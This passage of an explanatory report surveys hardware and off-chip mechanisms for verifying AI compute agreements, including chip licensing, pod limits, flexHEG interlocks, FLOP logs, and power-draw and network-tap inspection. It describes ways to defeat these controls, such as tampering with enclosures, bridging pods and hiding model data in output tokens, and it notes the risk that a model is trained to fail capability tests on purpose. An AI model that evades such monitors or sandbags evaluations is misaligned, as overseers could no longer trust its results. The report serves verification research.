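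An attacker might break the scheme by finding a bug in the license check, resetting the counter, glitching the circuit as it checks a signature, or rewriting a program to use parts of the chip that the counter doesn't measure. Stealing the issuer's private key would be far worse, because the thief could then write licenses for every chip that accepts that key's signatures.

Licensing also doesn't identify a cloud customer. The owner of a data center could load valid licenses and then rent the chips to anyone. A regulator could require to see customer records before renewing a license, which would give it regular leverage over the data center, but the regulator would still depend on the accuracy of those records.

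### The fixed set

RAND's other proposal limits the size of the cluster a chip can join. Training a leading model usually requires thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, while many ordinary uses need far fewer. The manufacturer groups chips into a fixed set, called a pod, before sale. Each chip checks the identity of the others and exchanges data at full speed only within the pod. Connections outside the pod are much slower, so an owner with 100 small pods can't easily combine them into one large training cluster.

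BIS once asked for comments on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte (GB) per second outside the pod, according to Ansari. The direct links on an H100 can carry 900 GB per second in total. Suppose two pods are training a model with 70 billion parameters and have to exchange one 2-byte number for each parameter, or 140 GB. This would take about 0.16 seconds at 900 GB per second and 140 seconds at 1 GB per second. If the pods had to do this after every training step, the limit would make the run impractical.

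But developers have created training methods that exchange data much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers synchronized their machines only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second transfer would add about 6 percent to the training time. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, using machines on different continents. It is unclear whether the approach can keep up with the most advanced models, but the fixed set looks much weaker than it did when RAND proposed it in 2024.

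O'Gara and colleagues identify other ways around the limit. An owner could route data through the server's main processor instead of the restricted links, though this would be slower. An attacker could also tamper with a few devices and use them as a bridge between pods. Because the attacker would need to compromise only those few, this could be much cheaper than breaking the license check on every chip.

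The design also makes repairs harder for honest owners. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a pod that accepts only its original members can't accept a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a more flexible version, in which a regulator caps the number of chips that can connect and can raise or lower the cap later. That makes repairs easier, but an attacker could raise the cap with a forged instruction.

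Chips with built-in limits of this kind don't exist yet. Ansari rates them speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness, and rates limits on a data center's external network equipment as achievable sooner. Either kind of limit would do little to enforce the remote-access rule, because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A Chinese company could run a model on many separate pods without linking them.

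### The dispute over disabling chips

Representative Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, also plans a bill that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. Nvidia has opposed anything that would let an outsider switch off a customer's chip.

Nvidia's position became public during a dispute with China. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the US government had just allowed it to sell to China again. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 5 blog post that GPUs should have neither back doors nor kill switches. He wrote that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with features for locating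 or erasing a phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them.

Reber's security argument is strongest against a system in which one key controls many chips. Offline licensing avoids part of the danger because the chip doesn't accept a shutdown command, which a hacker could send. But the issuer can still shut the chip down by refusing to renew its license, and an attack that took the issuer offline for a month could stop every chip that depended on it. Smaller licenses limit what a smuggler can do, but they would also make chips stop sooner after such an attack.

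Ansari argues that the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because other governments would object to giving a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, power over their infrastructure. A government could use that power in an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could use control over computing to hold back competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it. Any of these fears could reduce American firms' sales, and suspicion alone was enough to get Nvidia questioned.

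Supporters of HEMs reply that the Chip Security Act rules out requiring kill switches, so objections to disabling chips don't apply to the bill's location checks. Those objections do apply to offline licensing, and probably to Foster's plan if chips themselves enforce the licenses.

Supporters also distinguish a disclosed feature from a hidden back door. Customers can examine a published license check, hire experts to test it, and decide whether to buy the chip. Disclosure answers the charge of secret surveillance, but not the concern about who controls license renewal. It also does not guarantee that a product will succeed, as the Clipper chip failed even though the US government openly announced its access feature in 1993.

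Buyers could get something in return for accepting these mechanisms. In December 2024, CNAS recommended that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features that would exempt chips from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* develops a similar idea and includes fixed sets and offline licensing among the possible features. It recommends phasing in the requirements, because location checks could use functions already on advanced chips, while other mechanisms might need years of research.

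BIS already attaches conditions to some sales. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China if, among other things, total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50 percent of those to US customers. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Both conditions rely on company records, but a chip that could produce signed usage reports would let BIS check some of the recipient's claims.

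The offer will probably appeal more to buyers in Southeast Asia than to buyers in China. A Malaysian cloud company without an American parent now needs a license for advanced chips, and might accept a usage meter if that brought faster approval. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about an alleged back door, which the company denies, so they are unlikely to welcome a chip that needs a foreign government's permission to keep running.

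## Verifying an agreement between states that do not trust each other

If two rival governments agree to limit their AI training, both have to trust the same device to report accurately, protect their secrets and give the other side no hidden access. A trusted inspector could examine everything and reveal only whether each side had complied, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would accept. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they propose using an open device attached to each chip instead.

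### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that would work. The same week, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation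 on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

None of these reported commitments limits training or calls for a device on a chip, and there is no sign that any agreement in force would use one. The military principle would also be hard to check with such a device because, according to Petrie and colleagues, it is very difficult to make sure that nobody swaps out a monitored chip in a weapon once a conflict begins.

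### The flexHEG design

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a device that can either check whether a chip's use follows certain rules or enforce those rules. Researcher David Dalrymple developed the original concept. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it, which was published in April 2025.

The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and checks how the chip is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version called an interlock, which all data and instructions must pass through. The interlock can therefore record which chips exchange data, and encrypt what they send. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. The guarantee processor recomputes a random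 sample of the results to test whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. It then signs a short statement, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model.

The secure enclosure surrounds both processors and might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if someone drills through it. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if chips only report what they do. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases the secret keys when it detects tampering, and can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge from a capacitor. Destroying the chip matters when an agreement relies on chips to enforce its rules, because otherwise an owner could break the lock and keep using the chip. Cooling makes the enclosure harder to design, because an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or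 liquid has to carry out without leaving a path for an attacker's tools.

Parts of the design exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, which is only one of the data sources they discuss. They also cite a prototype enclosure that uses radio to detect intrusion, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Commercial security modules are more mature. Four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the US standard for such devices, and nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

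### Who may change the rules

A flexHEG accepts new rules only if enough of the parties have signed them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a simple arrangement:

1. A few major states or blocs act as approvers, and each holds a signing key.
2. All of them must sign any change to the rules.
3. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, so an owner can't keep using an old one forever.
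4. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

If the old rules could not be extended, one state could stop every chip by refusing to sign new ones. But approvers could abuse extensions by publicly signing stricter rules, then secretly extending the old ones for their own data centers. Attestation would expose any chip still running the old rules, unless its owner claimed to have lost the chip.

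An agreement that only verifies can let owners decide when to update, because each signed statement identifies the rules that the device checked.

### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four versions:

| Version | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | The chipmaker builds the parts into the chip or its circuit board | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development | Slow, and needs the chipmaker's help |
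| Retrofitted | Engineers add or replace a part, such as the network card | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms processors already in the machine | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Hard for outsiders to audit |
| Software | A trusted execution environment signs a record of the work | No figure, but relatively fast | The owner can run other software, and physical attacks may work |

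For the integrated version, changing the chip designs is estimated to take 1 to 4 years, and older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If chipmakers started today, both steps would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034, so a treaty signed in the next few years would have to begin with one of the less secure versions. Petrie and Aarne favor retrofitting the network card because they wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the largest data center projects. They think a dedicated project with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version.

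### Counting operations across thousands of chips

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run at the limit therefore needs:

10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips for 90 days

Someone has to reliably combine the counters from all the chips. A developer could claim that most of the chips were serving customers, or present one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

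Petrie and Aarne propose that the count travel with the data:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The chip's interlock gives itself a new identity number and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data and how many FLOP each had performed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

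A model's total is the sum of the entries in its log. Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total of 3,000 would already include A's 2,000, so A would count its own work twice and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which correctly add up to 3,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 32,000 chips would be less than 1 megabyte.

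A developer could still try to hide some of the FLOP used to train a model by exporting it half-trained and bringing it back as ordinary training data. To prevent this, an auditor could certify that incoming data came from people, or the interlock could reject large files until they had existed for some time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, a 10^27 FLOP training run split into pieces of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

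The method has two gaps. It assumes that each interlock can count its own chip's FLOP accurately, which is the metering problem again. It may also miss work that contributes to a model without sending it any data, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

### Would states keep the agreement?

A government might sign and then cheat to win the AI race. Aarne and Petrie model this as a game between two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth 0. An unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *c*, also worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

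*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie use *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1. Cheating then pays only if *q* is above 0.74, and they think verification could catch a cheater too early for that. If *c* exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, which is one-third in this case, cheating never pays. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The result depends heavily on *W*. If winning is worth 2, cheating becomes the better choice once *q* passes 0.56, so even a modest head start could be enough. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the original threshold of 0.74 would fall to 0.68. They base their 10 percent chance of catastrophe partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.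 But each government will act on its own estimate, and a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely has less reason to comply.

Verification also does better than automatic enforcement in the model. If chips only report how they are used, a state can resume its own program as soon as it detects cheating by its rival. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them may gain a long lead while its rival's chips remain locked.

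### Objections and replies

FlexHEG cannot enforce rules on chips already sold without it. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and some retrofitting. They expect good coverage because a few companies own most of the chips. But smuggled chips would be missing from the owners' records. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about 20 times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Until those chips wear out or become obsolete, a flexHEG agreement would have a serious gap.

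To guard against back doors in the device itself, the design would be open source, so each government could examine it and compare it with detailed scans of randomly chosen devices. Testing one device in every thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Each bloc could also supply its own guarantee processor. Every device would then contain both processors and lock if their outputs differed. These measures would make a back door much harder to use, but a government might still worry about a flaw too subtle for its engineers to find.

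A state that can tamper with one enclosure can't necessarily tamper with 32,000 without an inspector noticing. Random inspections, cameras and records of when each device lost power would all raise the risk of getting caught. Relying on detection works well for enforcing limits on large training runs, but not for protecting a model from theft, which may take only one compromised device. It also fails if the devices' shared firmware has a flaw.

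**Falling compute needs.** On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A treaty limit of 10^26 would have left those models unrestricted.

Aarne and Petrie reply that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so an agreement can focus on the moving frontier. That may be true, but Kaplan's statement shows how quickly a fixed limit can become outdated. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover runs that need only 3,200 chips for 90 days, and a cluster that small is easier to hide. The approvers could change the limit on flexHEG chips with a signed update, but they would have to negotiate separately over older chips. They could instead limit what models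 can do. That would require tests that a developer can't train a model to fail on purpose, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

### Checks that need no trusted chip

Inspectors could avoid much of the dispute over back doors by measuring a data center from outside its chips.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A gateway on the cluster's external connections computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and ask for the original data. The operator sends that data to a separate secure facility, which reruns the work without showing the data to the inspectors. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random requests have a 96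 percent chance of finding at least one.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces fields that could carry hidden messages. When it needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before either reveals its own, so neither can control the result.

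The biggest leak is in the AI's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always produce exactly the same output, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of this gap. The gateway is still only a design. It aims to stop the results of secret training from leaving, but it doesn't prevent the training itself, and it works only if inspectors can rule out every other connection.

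Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check what work a chip is doing from the current it draws. A probe around a power cable recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current patterns of permitted activity (answering prompts and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

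These results are strong, but they cover only one GPU and a small model with 168 million parameters. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, separate monitors on 32,000 GPUs would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against operators who adapt to it, or against a disguise that had cut the detection rate to as little as 43 percent in an earlier study.

The recordings of permitted work are another weak point. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one type of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known training.

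Power readings can also help set an upper limit on how much hidden computing is possible. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives such a limit from a power trace and reports that it becomes much tighter when inspectors can rerun the declared work.

### Combining the layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out six layers of verification. Some are on the chip, some are off it, and some depend on people. The methods include signed workload records, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programs.

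Verification needs several checks with different weaknesses, so that one trick does not defeat them all. Suppose an operator hides a training run in a data center that it says only serves customers. A compromised chip might sign a false FLOP count, but the operator would also have to make the power draw look like ordinary use, get the results past the network tap, and keep the staff quiet. If three checks each missed 30 percent of violations, together they would miss only 2.7 percent if they failed independently, but still 30 percent if they always failed together. Network and power checks share a weakness, because both depend on inspectors having secure access to the site.

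Neither can find an undeclared data center. To find one, the parties would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to look for unexplained new buildings in satellite images and for AI researchers whose behavior suddenly changes.
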